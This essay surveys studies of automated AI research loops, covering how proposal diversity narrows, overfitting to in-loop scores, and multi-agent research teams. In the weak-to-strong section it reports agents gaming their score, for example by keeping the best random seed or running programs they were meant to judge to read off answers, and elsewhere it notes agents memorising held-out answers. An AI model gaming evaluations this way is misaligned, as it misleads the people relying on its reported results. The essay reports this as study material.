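A theorem about human learning describes a similar loop. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) considers a chain of learners who all start with the same prior, the probabilities they give to each hypothesis before seeing any data. Each learner sees only data that the previous one produced, updates the prior by Bayes' rule, picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior probabilities, and produces data for the next learner. If the chain can reach every hypothesis, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches its prior probability further along the chain, whatever the first learner believed.

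Suppose there are two hypotheses, A with a prior of 0.8 and B with a prior of 0.2. Each learner passes on one observation, which points to the hypothesis that the learner holds 70% of the time. The next learner's posterior for A is then

- 0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.90 if the observation points to A, and
- 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63 if it points to B.

After a learner who holds A, the chance that the next one also holds A is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.63 = 0.82. After a learner who holds B, the chance that the next one holds A is 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.63 = 0.71. If p is the long-run share of learners who hold A, then

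p = 0.82p + 0.71(1 − p), which gives p = 0.8.

If we draw a hypothesis from the prior and generate data from it, a new hypothesis drawn from the posterior given those data also follows the prior.

If B is true and the first learner knows it, the second learner will still hold A with probability 0.71 and the third with probability 0.79. Every learner reasons correctly, but knowledge of the truth disappears because no new evidence from the world enters the chain. A single learner who made 20 observations, 14 of them pointing to B, would favour B by about 220 to 1.

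For language models, the counterpart of the prior would be what a model tends to say as a result of its training. Some of the findings fit this idea. Each model settled in its own region, and a classifier correctly identified which of five models had written a given round of conversation 97% of the time. Groups of three different models ended up within the range of the single-model groups.

The analogy also fails because the theorem doesn't predict collapse. It predicts a return to the whole prior, in which B keeps turning up a fifth of the time. Collapse would occur if, for instance, each learner adopted the more probable hypothesis instead of sampling. Every learner after the first would then hold A, because A is more probable after either observation. Low temperatures or preference training might have a similar effect on a language model.

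The learners in the chain also lose information about how it began, whereas the models in conversation can see their history and stayed close to their starting point. Finally, nobody has shown that a model in conversation samples from a posterior over a fixed set of hypotheses. The theorem explains why a loop without evidence can't be expected to correct its initial assumptions, but the numbers in the example don't apply to models in conversation.

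### Groups of models that propose research

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents discussed a machine-learning topic for several rounds and then wrote a research proposal. They could search the literature but, unlike parallel agents that run experiments, never learned whether an idea worked. Most settings used DeepSeek-V3 and covered 20 topics, with 50 separate discussions per topic. The Vendi scores measure how much final proposals differ between groups, not how much ideas change during one conversation. Five doctoral students compared sets of proposals, and their majority judgement agreed with the Vendi score 87% of the time.

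| Group | Vendi score, all topics together | Quality out of 10, judged by a model |
|---|---|---|
| First-year PhD students, no leader | 8.08 | 7.88 |
| Leader and collaborators | 6.93 | 8.03 |
| Mixed levels of seniority | 6.08 | 8.32 |
| Senior researchers without distinct roles | 5.57 | 7.95 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 |

Chen, Tong and colleagues conclude that authority suppresses diversity, and the transcripts offer some support. In about 61% of the discussions with a leader, collaborators opened their messages with deferential phrases such as "Building on", and they disagreed openly in fewer than 1%. The collaborators' messages were also more similar to the leader's opening (average similarity 0.63) than the students' messages were to the first speaker's (0.44).

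The scores support this conclusion less well. In the table, groups with a leader are more varied than groups without roles. In one test, scores within single topics, which leave out differences between topics, reverse this order, with 2.29 for groups with a leader and 3.09 for groups without roles. But another comparison in the same paper implies a score of 1.66 for what appears to be the same setting without roles, which would make groups with a leader more varied. The effect of a leader is therefore uncertain.

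The advantage of junior roles disappears just as easily when the setup changes. When Chen, Tong and colleagues gave all groups the same flat structure, senior roles scored slightly higher than junior ones (3.02 against 2.89). When every agent could see the full discussion, senior roles scored 3.13 and junior ones 2.24. They interpret this to mean that expertise reduces diversity only when combined with hierarchy.

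Larger groups helped a little. The average score within a topic rose 7%, from 3.09 with three agents to 3.32 with seven.

The results on communication also complicate the paper's advice to preserve independence. Agents that wrote their first thoughts without seeing each other's produced more variety early on than agents in the standard discussion. But in groups of senior-researcher agents, the final proposals were more varied when everyone could see everything from the start than when they began by writing privately (3.13 against 2.67). The order was the same with GPT-5.1, which scored 2.82 with full visibility, 2.53 with private writing first and 1.66 with the standard discussion.

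A stronger model did not reliably produce more diversity. In the standard discussion among experts, GPT-5.1's diversity score was 46% lower than the one reported for DeepSeek-V3. With the student roles, the two models scored about the same (2.87 and 2.76), so the stronger model's disadvantage depended on the roles.

Mixing models had the clearest benefit. Student groups made up of DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.40, compared with 2.76 for DeepSeek-V3 alone, and were more varied on 19 of the 20 topics. In a smaller test on five topics, mixing raised the score of expert groups by 34% but did not improve the score of student groups.

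Kong and colleagues found no such benefit from mixing models in conversations without a task, although they ran only three mixed conversations. Hodel and West (2025) found in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* that mixing can also help when small models train on each other's output. Over ten rounds of retraining, four models that split the data predicted human text better on average than one model trained on all of it. A research task may give models more opportunity to use their different knowledge, but no experiment has yet compared mixed groups with and without a task under otherwise equal conditions.

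## An agent that repeatedly edits training code

An agent that edits training code can find out whether its ideas work, unlike the models that Kong and colleagues put in conversation, because it runs every proposal and gets a score. In tests on four tasks, He and colleagues found that this feedback didn't keep the search varied. The agent went on changing different lines of code but increasingly made the same few kinds of change, and less than half of the improvement in its own score carried over to other tests.

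### Karpathy's loop

Karpathy's autoresearch keeps an edit to the training script only if the score improves after a five-minute run. The agent may change anything in the script, including the architecture and the optimiser (the rule that updates the model's weights), but not the code that prepares the data. The score is the number of bits the trained model uses to encode each byte of unseen text, so models that split text into different units can be compared fairly. Because the training time is fixed, a larger network is kept only if it improves the score despite training more slowly. Developers have since adapted the loop to several other coding agents, listed in *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026).

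The keep-or-discard rule makes the loop a hill climber, which only moves from the current best script to a better one. If two edits help only together, the loop tries the first, measures no gain and discards it before trying the second.

### Different lines, the same kinds of change

He and colleagues ran this loop on four tasks, each with three sets of tests. The agent sees only the in-loop score. The audit tests measure related abilities on other data, and the blind test is used only after the run has ended.

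| Task | In-loop score | Audit tests | Blind test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a language model with 124 million parameters | Prediction error on text from the training source | Prediction of other texts (LAMBADA, C4) | Prediction of Wikipedia text |
| Teach a 1-billion-parameter model to follow instructions | Win rate on 500 prompts | General knowledge (MMLU), exact instructions (IFEval) | Win rate on 500 other instructions |
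| Train a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason | School maths problems (GSM8K) | Science questions (ARC-Easy), harder maths (MATH-500) | Other maths problems (SVAMP) |
| Improve the prompts of a fixed 3-billion-parameter model | Science questions (ARC-Easy) | Harder science (ARC-Challenge), common sense (CommonsenseQA) | Other science questions (OpenBookQA) |

The proposer was Claude Opus 4.7. Most runs lasted 300 iterations, with three repeats per task except the first, which had five. Some measurements extend to 500 iterations.

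Surface diversity, the average character-by-character difference between recent edits, barely changed on any of the four tasks. On the instruction task it stayed between 0.66 and 0.68, where 0 means identical edits. But the number of active clusters of edit descriptions fell by 50% to 70% over 500 iterations. On the instruction task, entropy over nine kinds of edit fell from 1.76 nats at iteration 30 to 1.18 at iteration 300, equivalent to going from about 5.8 equally common kinds to 3.3.

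In the logs of the first task, the initial 50 or so iterations mixed changes to the optimiser, the architecture and the data. By iteration 200, 74% of accepted edits adjusted the learning-rate schedule or the optimiser's settings. In one run, the loop lengthened the warm-up from 200 steps to 240 at iteration 257 and shortened it to 220 at iteration 289. In between, it adjusted the decay period, the peak learning rate and a momentum setting. A monitor that compared only the text of the edits would not have detected this narrowing.

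The result doesn't depend much on how the edits are classified. In 300 edits from the instruction task labelled by three people, entropy fell from 1.72 to 1.21. It also fell with four broad categories, 17 narrow ones and categories regrouped at random. On the first task, a program that read the code directly, without a language model, classified 71% of late edits as optimiser or schedule changes.

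He and colleagues repeated the instruction task with GPT-5.2 and Llama-3.3-70B as proposers. The search narrowed with both, most severely with Llama. It also narrowed in Aider, a code-editing program that produces longer edits. Aider's surface diversity was higher (0.74), but its final entropy was nearly the same (1.22).

These figures mainly describe accepted edits. They show what the loop kept, and the agent's full set of proposals may have been more varied.

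### Gains that disappear on other tests

On the reasoning task, the plain loop raised the school maths score by 11.7 points, from 31.2% to 42.9%. The audit scores rose by 4.5 points for science questions and 4.4 for harder maths, so 38% of the in-loop gain carried over. This share ranged from 38% to 49% across all four tasks, and from 35% to 46% on the blind tests.

One reason for such losses is that the loop selects on a proxy, a score that stands in for the ability people want. Any score from a limited sample is partly luck. With 500 prompts and a true win rate near 40%, the standard error is about 2.2 points. If an agent tried 300 equally good scripts with independent errors, the best would look about six points better than it was. Real scripts share most of their code, so the effect would be smaller, but the loop still picks the best of many attempts on the same prompts. *What Fits (Into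 Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) defines this kind of overfitting as the gap between a model's score on the reused sample and its expected score on the population the sample comes from.

The audit tests also cover different subjects from the in-loop test, so they measure something broader. An edit that improves school maths may be a real improvement even if it does little for science questions. He and colleagues tested the audits on edits whose value they already knew. On average, 93% of the gain carried over for 12 established improvements from published training recipes, compared with 11% for eight edits they designed to exploit the in-loop test. The audits can therefore distinguish good edits from bad ones, but the study doesn't report scores on fresh examples from the in-loop source, which would separate luck from narrow but real gains. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a design that could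 help, in which the search uses one set of hidden labels and the final choice among candidates uses another.

Large losses aren't inevitable. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes twelve runs in which agents wrote software to detect and divide up recordings of Quran recitation. All twelve beat an empty starting program on held-out data, by a factor of 3 to 25. Some agents had memorised answers, but this stopped once the instructions included a paragraph about the held-out test.

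### Why the accepted edits narrow

He and colleagues propose a three-part cause. First, the proposer tends to propose kinds of edit common in its training data, such as learning-rate changes. Second, small adjustments improve the score slightly but reliably, while structural changes often make it worse, so the loop accepts a larger share of the small ones. Third, the agent sees its accepted edits and imitates them.

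Suppose that 50% of proposals concern the learning rate and 10% the architecture, and that the loop accepts 20% of the learning-rate proposals and 5% of the architecture proposals. Learning-rate edits then outnumber architecture edits 5 to 1 among proposals but 20 to 1 among accepted edits. If the agent's new proposals copy the accepted ratio, the ratio among the next accepted edits will be 80 to 1. This would happen even if architecture edits brought the larger real benefit.

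The first two parts are plausible, but nobody has tested the third by hiding the accepted edits from the agent.

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) put more of the blame on the keep-or-discard rule. Their agent ran about 100 experiments over ten weeks to improve an image-recognition network. Nine of its first 13 ideas worked, but only six of the next 29 did, with an average gain of 0.17 percentage points. After the agent gained access to research papers, the share of its proposals that changed the code rather than only the settings rose from 5% to 76%. Because the model was the same, Safdar and Saadeldin take this as evidence that the workflow matters more than the agent's own tendencies. But they authorised code changes and asked for new mechanisms at the same time as they provided the papers, so the increase is hard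 to interpret.

The rule also can't explain everything in that run, because it determines only where the next edit starts and leaves the agent free to propose any kind of edit. Late in the run, the agent wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family" and then proposed another variation on its current design. After a bold idea failed, it made only cautious proposals for several rounds, even when the instructions allowed another bold one.

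### Three additions to the loop

The remedy that He and colleagues tested is called Diversity-Aware Proposal Sampling. It changes the loop in three places:

- **Reweighting rare kinds.** The agent writes eight candidate edits, and the loop picks one at random, with weights that favour kinds it has rarely accepted. At the standard setting the weight is 1/p, where p is the kind's share of the last 20 accepted edits. A kind with a 50% share gets a weight of 2, and one with a 5% share gets 20.
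- **Rejecting near-repeats.** The loop drops a candidate if the cosine similarity between its description and any in the archive exceeds 0.85.
- **Reverting.** Every ten iterations, the loop compares the in-loop gain with the audit gain. If the gap is too large, it restores the last script with an acceptable gap and tells the agent that it has done so, without revealing the audit scores. This happened 2.7 times per run on average.

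The table gives averages over the four tasks after 300 iterations.

| Version | Uses audit scores | In-loop gain (plain loop = 100) | Share of gain on audit tests | Fall in active clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | No | 100 | 44% | 68% |
| Temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.7 | No | 94 | 46% | 61% |
| R-Diverse | No | 90 | 56% | 39% |
| PRISM | No | 95 | 59% | 34% |
| Reweighting only | No | 99 | 58% | 46% |
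| Rejecting near-repeats only | No | 98 | 61% | 39% |
| Reweighting and rejecting | No | 99 | 71% | 28% |
| Choosing the checkpoint with the best audit score | Yes | 91 | 62% | 66% |
| Reverting only | Yes | 95 | 67% | 55% |
| All three additions | Yes | 98 | 79% | 21% |
| Random search | No | 50 | 78% | Not reported |

Raising the temperature had little effect, as in the conversations Kong and colleagues studied. Changing the prompt may not do much either. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), a prompt paragraph asking an agent to borrow mechanisms from other fields led it to combine mechanisms earlier but did not improve the final results.

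R-Diverse and PRISM are published methods for models that train on questions they generate themselves. R-Diverse penalises similarity to stored items, and PRISM rewards proposals that cover more clusters. Both helped, but less than the combination of reweighting and rejecting, and both reduced the in-loop gain more. Reverting contributed most to the share of the gain that carried over, while the other two additions did more to keep the edits varied. The full remedy also kept its advantage on the blind tests, where 74% of its gain carried over, compared with 41% for the plain loop. It added about 1.4% to the running time.

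One result contradicts the proposed cause, that the agent favours familiar kinds of edit. If that were the main problem, reweighting the kinds should reduce the narrowing more than rejecting repeats does, as He and colleagues predicted. But rejecting repeats worked better, with a 39% fall in clusters against 46% for reweighting. The strength of the reweighting also made almost no difference. Repetition of particular ideas may therefore matter more than the preference for familiar kinds of edit.

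The size of each contribution is also uncertain. When He and colleagues relaxed the similarity limit to 0.95 on the instruction task, the loop rejected almost nothing, and the share that carried over dropped to 51%. A nearly identical setup, with reweighting and reverting but no rejection, averaged 74% over the four tasks, which is a bigger difference than such similar setups should produce.

### Whether narrowing causes the overfitting

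In the plain loop, the edits narrowed while the gap between in-loop and audit gains widened, but both could have happened over time without one causing the other. The version with reweighting and rejecting is a better test because it changes the variety of edits without using audit scores. The share of the in-loop gain that carried over rose from 44% to 71%, and from 41% to 67% on the blind tests, so keeping the search varied seems to reduce overfitting.

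Narrowing is only one cause, however. Choosing the checkpoint with the best audit score raised the share to 62%, even though the number of clusters fell almost as much as in the plain loop. A search can narrow and still return a sound result if someone checks its candidates on other data.

Rejecting near-repeats both pushes the agent towards other kinds of edit and limits how often it can adjust the same setting. Each new value for the warm-up period is another chance to get a lucky score, so fewer such attempts could reduce overfitting even if variety itself had no benefit. An experiment could separate these effects by allowing many small adjustments spread evenly over all nine kinds of edit, but He and colleagues did not run one.

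Random search provides another clue. It collects a pool of 200 edits from the proposer at the start and then picks from the pool at random, so the scores never influence what it tries next. Its gains carried over about as well as those of the full remedy, but its in-loop gain was only half as large. Multiplying each in-loop gain by the share that carried over gives the improvement on the audit tests:

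| Task | Plain loop | Random search | All three additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (nats per token) | 0.058 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
| Instructions (points) | 4.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| Reasoning (points) | 4.4 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| Prompts (points) | 4.6 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

Random search, which picked at random from the agent's first ideas, achieved 81% to 98% of the plain loop's audited improvement. Most of the plain loop's apparent advantage therefore appeared only on the metric it was optimizing. This suggests that overfitting is worse when proposals respond to the scores, but random search also had a smaller in-loop gain, so less of it could disappear in the audit. Comparing the two methods at the same in-loop gain would be fairer.

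The last column also makes justified convergence an unlikely explanation. If learning-rate adjustments had been the only useful edits left, forcing the agent to try other kinds should have made the results worse. Instead, the audited improvement was 66% to 91% larger than the plain loop's.

### Other loops and the limits of the evidence

Narrowing barely affected the in-loop score in the study by He and colleagues, but it can have a larger effect in other setups. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B choose values for 14 settings in Karpathy's task. On average, its choices for a setting had a standard deviation of 3.5% of the permitted range, compared with 27% for random search. The model improved the score only from 0.991 to 0.990 bits per byte, while random search reached 0.987 and the best conventional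 method 0.977. Variety alone wasn't enough to match the best conventional method. Another method based on the same model varied the settings almost as widely as random search, but nearly half of its trials ran out of memory, and it reached only 0.986.

In *Bilevel Autoresearch*, Qu and Lu (2026) let a model rewrite the search procedure while the loop was running. The plain loop improved the score by about 0.009 in 30 iterations. With rewriting, the improvements in three repeats were 0.065, 0.011 and 0.058. In the best repeat, the model added tabu search, an established method that temporarily forbids recent moves, which is similar to rejecting near-repeats. The results vary widely across only three repeats, and Qu and Lu report only in-loop scores.

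In a much longer search, narrowing was temporary and probably justified. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments by two agents trying to detect collisions in dashcam videos. Entropy over the configurations fell from 2.8 to 0.8 as the agents settled on one pretrained video model, and later rose to 3.8. Li attributes the recovery to instructions that required diverse proposals, but did no comparison run without them. The best results of a separate random search used the same video model, so the agents had good reason to prefer it.

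The experiments by He and colleagues used small models and short training runs, mostly with three repeats. A single run with an 8-billion-parameter model gave similar results. A single run of 1,000 iterations narrowed further, to about 2.6 effective kinds, and only 31% of its gain carried over. Some of the published numbers are also inconsistent. For example, the paper gives the final gap on the instruction task as 0.17, but the scores imply 0.048.

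The nine kinds of edit come from logs of machine-learning experiments and would not suit other fields. He and colleagues drew up seven new categories for one test outside machine learning, in which they asked the agent to speed up a program that analyses log files. The number of clusters fell from 11 to 5 in 150 iterations, and 58% of the gain carried over without the remedy, compared with 81% with it. The test had only two repeats.

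## Nine AI researchers working in parallel

The coding agent that He and colleagues studied worked alone, and its edits became less varied during the run. Several agents working at once could explore a wider range of ideas, but copies of the same model may all start with the same ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran teams of nine agents on one research problem at Anthropic. The team whose agents each received their own loosely worded direction did much better than the team without directions, although the researchers ran only one team of each kind.

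### The task and its score

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one four billion. In the main task, a model reads two chat replies and picks the one people preferred. The weak model labels the training examples, often wrongly, and the agents look for a training method that makes the strong model better at the task than the weak one.

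The score is the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

Suppose the teacher gets 60% right and the student would reach 80% if trained on correct labels. A method that brings the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days (800 hours in total) and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment and decided for itself how to proceed. It could submit predictions to a server that returned the score, post findings to a shared forum, and download the other agents' code.

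The two scores don't fairly compare people and agents. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as often as they liked, which in effect let them optimise on the test set. Some agents also exploited the score, for example by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that scored best. On a coding task, one agent ran the programs it was supposed to judge and read off the answers. The team disqualified hacks like these, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

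The best method also worked on two other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. Wen and colleagues tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise.

### Teams with and without assigned directions

The directions were deliberately vague. One agent's prompt suggested tools for examining a model's internals, and another's suggested giving some training examples more weight than others. A second team of nine started without directions. The team with directions improved faster and produced the score of 0.97. According to Anthropic, the other team ended at almost three times the human score, which means a little under 0.69.

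To track variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods, such as data filtering, ensembles and self-training (in which the student learns from its own predictions). At each point in the run, they calculated the entropy of the active agents' distribution across these families. Entropy fell quickly when the agents had no directions, because they gathered in a few families, especially self-training, while agents given directions stayed spread out.

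Nine agents can work on at most nine of the eleven families at once, so the maximum entropy is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, not the log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits that eleven equally common families would give. If five agents worked on self-training and the other four each had a family to themselves, the entropy would be 1.88 bits, equivalent to 3.7 equally common families. The maximum falls as agents finish. It is 2.32 bits when five remain, the fewest for which the curves are drawn, so a late decline in entropy may partly reflect a smaller team.

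This measure compares agents with each other at a single moment, so it doesn't show how much each one explored. Nine agents would get the maximum score if each stayed fixated on a different family, and zero if they all moved together through all eleven families. The team with directions started with high entropy by design, so the more informative result is that the agents stayed spread across families even though they could read about each other's successes.

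### Variety, content and chance

Variety should help a team that is judged by its best result. Suppose that each direction has a 20% chance of containing an excellent method, and that any agent working on a direction will find the method if it is there. Nine agents then have a 20% chance of success if they all work on the same direction, and an 87% chance if they each work on a different, unrelated direction, although the directions are no better on average.

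But the directions also contained information, because the researchers who chose them knew the problem. One direction may have pointed to a method that the other team would never have tried. An experiment could separate the effect of this information from the effect of variety by giving all nine agents the same direction and repeating this for each direction on the list. If the best of these teams matched the mixed team, one good hint would be enough to explain the result.

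More than one direction seems to have been useful. Wen and colleagues describe five quite different methods, with scores from 0.62 to 0.93. The highest-scoring one searches the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that separates true answers from false ones. Another tests whether examples that the strong model represents similarly have the same label, and drops those that fit poorly. Three of the five beat the final score of the team without directions, so they presumably came from the team with directions.

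Chance is harder to rule out because the agents in a team read each other's findings, so one lucky discovery can raise all nine scores. The comparison therefore has only one independent result per condition, despite involving 18 agents. The confidence bands around the entropy curves come from resampling individual agents, so they don't measure how much a second pair of teams would have differed from the first.

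### Specific ideas and shared findings

Wen and colleagues also report that vague directions worked better than specific ideas in development runs, though they did not validate this at full scale. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the agents made much less progress. The pool was heavily skewed towards self-training, much as most of the 4,000 ideas that Si and colleagues collected were repeats. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it.

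The other problem was that many ideas sounded principled and then failed. An agent committed to such an idea kept using computing time on it, whereas an agent with a vague direction could change course after the first bad results. Wen and colleagues give a similar reason for avoiding fixed workflows, and for preferring agents that read their own training logs to evolutionary search, which uses only the scores.

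They also compared three ways of sharing findings: a database with keyword search, a search tool, and a full copy of all findings in each agent's environment. Full copies worked best; with the other two, agents found only what they thought to look for.

Sharing can make a search broader or narrower. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that the diversity of GPT-4o's product ideas dropped sharply when each idea came from a separate session. An agent that can see what others have tried can avoid repeating it. But a forum also shows which method is performing best, and agents that all build on that method end up in the same family of methods.

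### Human ideas as starting points

According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the only meaningful role people played in the April experiment was proposing research directions. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether this kind of human guidance improves the results.

Their agents tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours, with a shared forum and a leaderboard. A method's score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed, combined over several benchmarks. For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark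 the agents had never seen.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven behaviours that the researchers covered, but the researchers had no chance to test and revise their proposals. In the more relevant comparison, 30 runs that each started from a human idea scored similarly to 30 that did not.

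A further test on jailbreaks comes closest to the April comparison. It had three types of team, each run seven times: five agents with no human idea, five that shared one idea, and five with a different idea each. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the differences were within the margin of error. Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured entropy over eight families of methods in a moving window of eleven proposals. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams with a shared idea. That advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all three types were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to 1.3 equally common families.

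This is better evidence on assigned starting points than the April experiment because it has seven runs per type instead of one. But the different ideas did not keep the search varied for long, so the result doesn't show that variety is useless. Agents were instructed to implement the human idea first but could switch if something else clearly won, and they could see what was winning on the leaderboard. The starting points were also complete proposals, which had already done worse than vague directions in the development runs. Repeating the April design with several teams per condition would be more informative.

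Chen, Wen and Kirchner also conclude that broader exploration isn't associated with better performance, but the evidence for this is weak. Over the ten main runs, entropy stayed near half of its maximum and fell slightly while the best score so far rose. That score can never fall, so it would rise whether or not variety helped. The runs reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter, which could mean that early exploration was productive or that the easy gains came first.

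In many of the runs, the range of proposed methods narrowed severely. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Some of this convergence may be justified. On two behaviours, the agents switched to preference optimisation midway through the run because it had started to score better.

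Two smaller tests changed the search itself. Removing the forum and leaderboard lowered the best score on sycophancy from 23.3% to 17.1%, but each condition had a single run, and repeats of the same condition varied by more than that difference. In the other, a judge model rejected any proposal it did not find surprising enough. The winning methods became more novel and scored as well as before or better. In a separate audit based on simulated conversations, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse.

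### Whether varied ideas improve results

Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*. They analysed 11,000 runs by agents, covering six language models and two agent designs, on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Agents earn a medal if they would have placed high enough among the human entrants. For the first five or so ideas on each task, the researchers recorded which type of machine-learning model the agent planned to train and calculated the entropy of these choices.

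Agents with higher entropy won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. However, the points form two clusters, one of three stronger language models with varied plans and one of three weaker models with less varied plans. The correlation may therefore arise because stronger models are better at both planning and coding. The entropy also combines all 75 tasks, so an agent that proposed the same suitable method five times on each task could score high if the suitable method differed between tasks. Counting the types of model planned within each task avoids this problem. The stronger language models planned 3.5 different types on average, compared with 2.8 for the weaker ones.

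Audran-Reiss and colleagues then reduced diversity deliberately, using DeepSeek-R1 on 22 tasks with ten repeats. Normally, the agent sees its earlier ideas and is prompted for something different and for increasing complexity. In the low-diversity version, it saw the same information but had to propose something similar. The share of tasks on which it planned at most two types of model rose from 40% to 70%.

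| Agent design | Ideas | Tasks with a medal | Tasks with a valid entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | Normal | 45.5% | 98% |
| Greedy search | Similar | 38.6% | 92% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Normal | 47.0% | 98% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Similar | 38.6% | 90% |

The medal rate fell by 6.9 points for one design and 8.4 for the other. About half of the drop came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. There, the low-diversity agents kept trying to use a language model called T5 and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried other methods that worked. Variety therefore helped partly because an agent that couldn't implement one idea had others to try, and this benefit should shrink as models get better at coding.

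The experiment shows that forcing an agent to repeat itself hurts its performance, but it doesn't show that more variety than usual would help. The prompt change also removed the request for increasing complexity, which may have had its own effects. Changing the temperature from 0.05 to 2 left the medal rate between 44% and 46%.

Evidence from other benchmarks is mixed. In *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on quantitative finance research, runs tended to score higher when the ideas within a round were less alike (a rank correlation of −0.43 between similarity and score over 28 runs). But that benchmark limits how strongly the accepted trading signals may correlate with each other, so it partly rewards variety by design.

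Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, found no such relationship. They ran six agent designs on 18 machine-learning research tasks, all with GPT-5.4, and clustered the versions of the code that each run produced. Across 324 runs, the correlation between the number of clusters per step and the final improvement was 0.01. This is a weak test of whether variety helps within a task, because the correlation pools all the tasks, and the typical improvement ranged from about 0.01 on one task to 0.9 on another. An earlier study, also called *FML-bench* (2025), found that agents with more varied exploration tended to do better when the language model was the same.

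Karpathy's keep-or-discard loop nearly matched the best tree search in the newer study, with an average improvement of 0.192 against 0.193. Zou and colleagues suggest that the value of breadth depends on how often small changes succeed. When they divided the tasks this way, the loop ranked first among the agents where improvements were common and sixth where they were rare. An agent that began with the same loop and branched out only when it got stuck averaged 0.208. The text competitions in the study by Audran-Reiss and colleagues fit this explanation, because an agent whose first idea keeps failing has the most to gain from trying a different one.

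## Training a model on the results of its own ideas

In most of the loops described so far, the proposer's weights stay fixed and the results change only its input. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out model-written ideas and uses their scores both to train the proposer with reinforcement learning and, separately, to guide an evolutionary search with fixed weights. Reinforcement learning raised the average score but not the best one, and on one task the model ended up proposing one of the same two ideas more than nine times out of ten.

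### An automatic executor for research ideas

The executor takes an idea written in plain language. A language model drafts ten versions of the code change, revises any that don't fit the existing code, and submits the first one that does. A scheduler then finds free processors, runs the experiment and returns the score.

In the pre-training task, the ideas are meant to improve the code that trains a language model with 124 million parameters for 25 minutes. The score is 1 divided by the prediction error, so higher is better. The original code has an error of 3.255, which gives a score of 0.307. In the maths task, the ideas are meant to improve the algorithm that trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems. The score is the share of test problems solved, and the original code scores 0.48. An idea whose code fails to run scores 0 on either task.

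### A higher average without a better best idea

The model trained to propose ideas was Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. In each round it wrote 256 ideas for the maths task or 128 for the pre-training task. The training method, GRPO, makes ideas more likely if they score above their group's average and less likely if they score below it.

On the maths task, the average score rose from 0.253 to 0.343 in 40 rounds. On the pre-training task, it rose from 0.194 to 0.246 in 68 rounds. The best score in each round fluctuated on both tasks, with no clear upward trend.

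Both final averages are below the score of the original code, at least partly because failed runs scored zero. On the pre-training task, a decrease in failed runs could explain the whole improvement. If every idea that ran had only matched the original code, the rise in the average from 0.194 to 0.246 would mean that the share of ideas that ran rose from 63% to 80%. Si and colleagues describe the change as a fall in average error from 5.150 to 4.066, but those figures are the reciprocals of averages that include the zeros.

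A breakthrough also raised the score only slightly. The best pre-training idea in the study, which came from the evolutionary search, had an error of 3.141 and so a score of 0.318, less than 4% above the original code's score. If the code for this idea failed more than about 3.5% of the time, a trivial change that always ran would score higher on average.

The reasoning that the model writes before each idea also became much shorter during training, while the ideas stayed about the same length. In the first 20 rounds, the 30% of ideas with the longest reasoning more often failed to run than the 30% with the shortest. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning leads to more complex ideas, which the executor implements less reliably, so training favours shorter reasoning.

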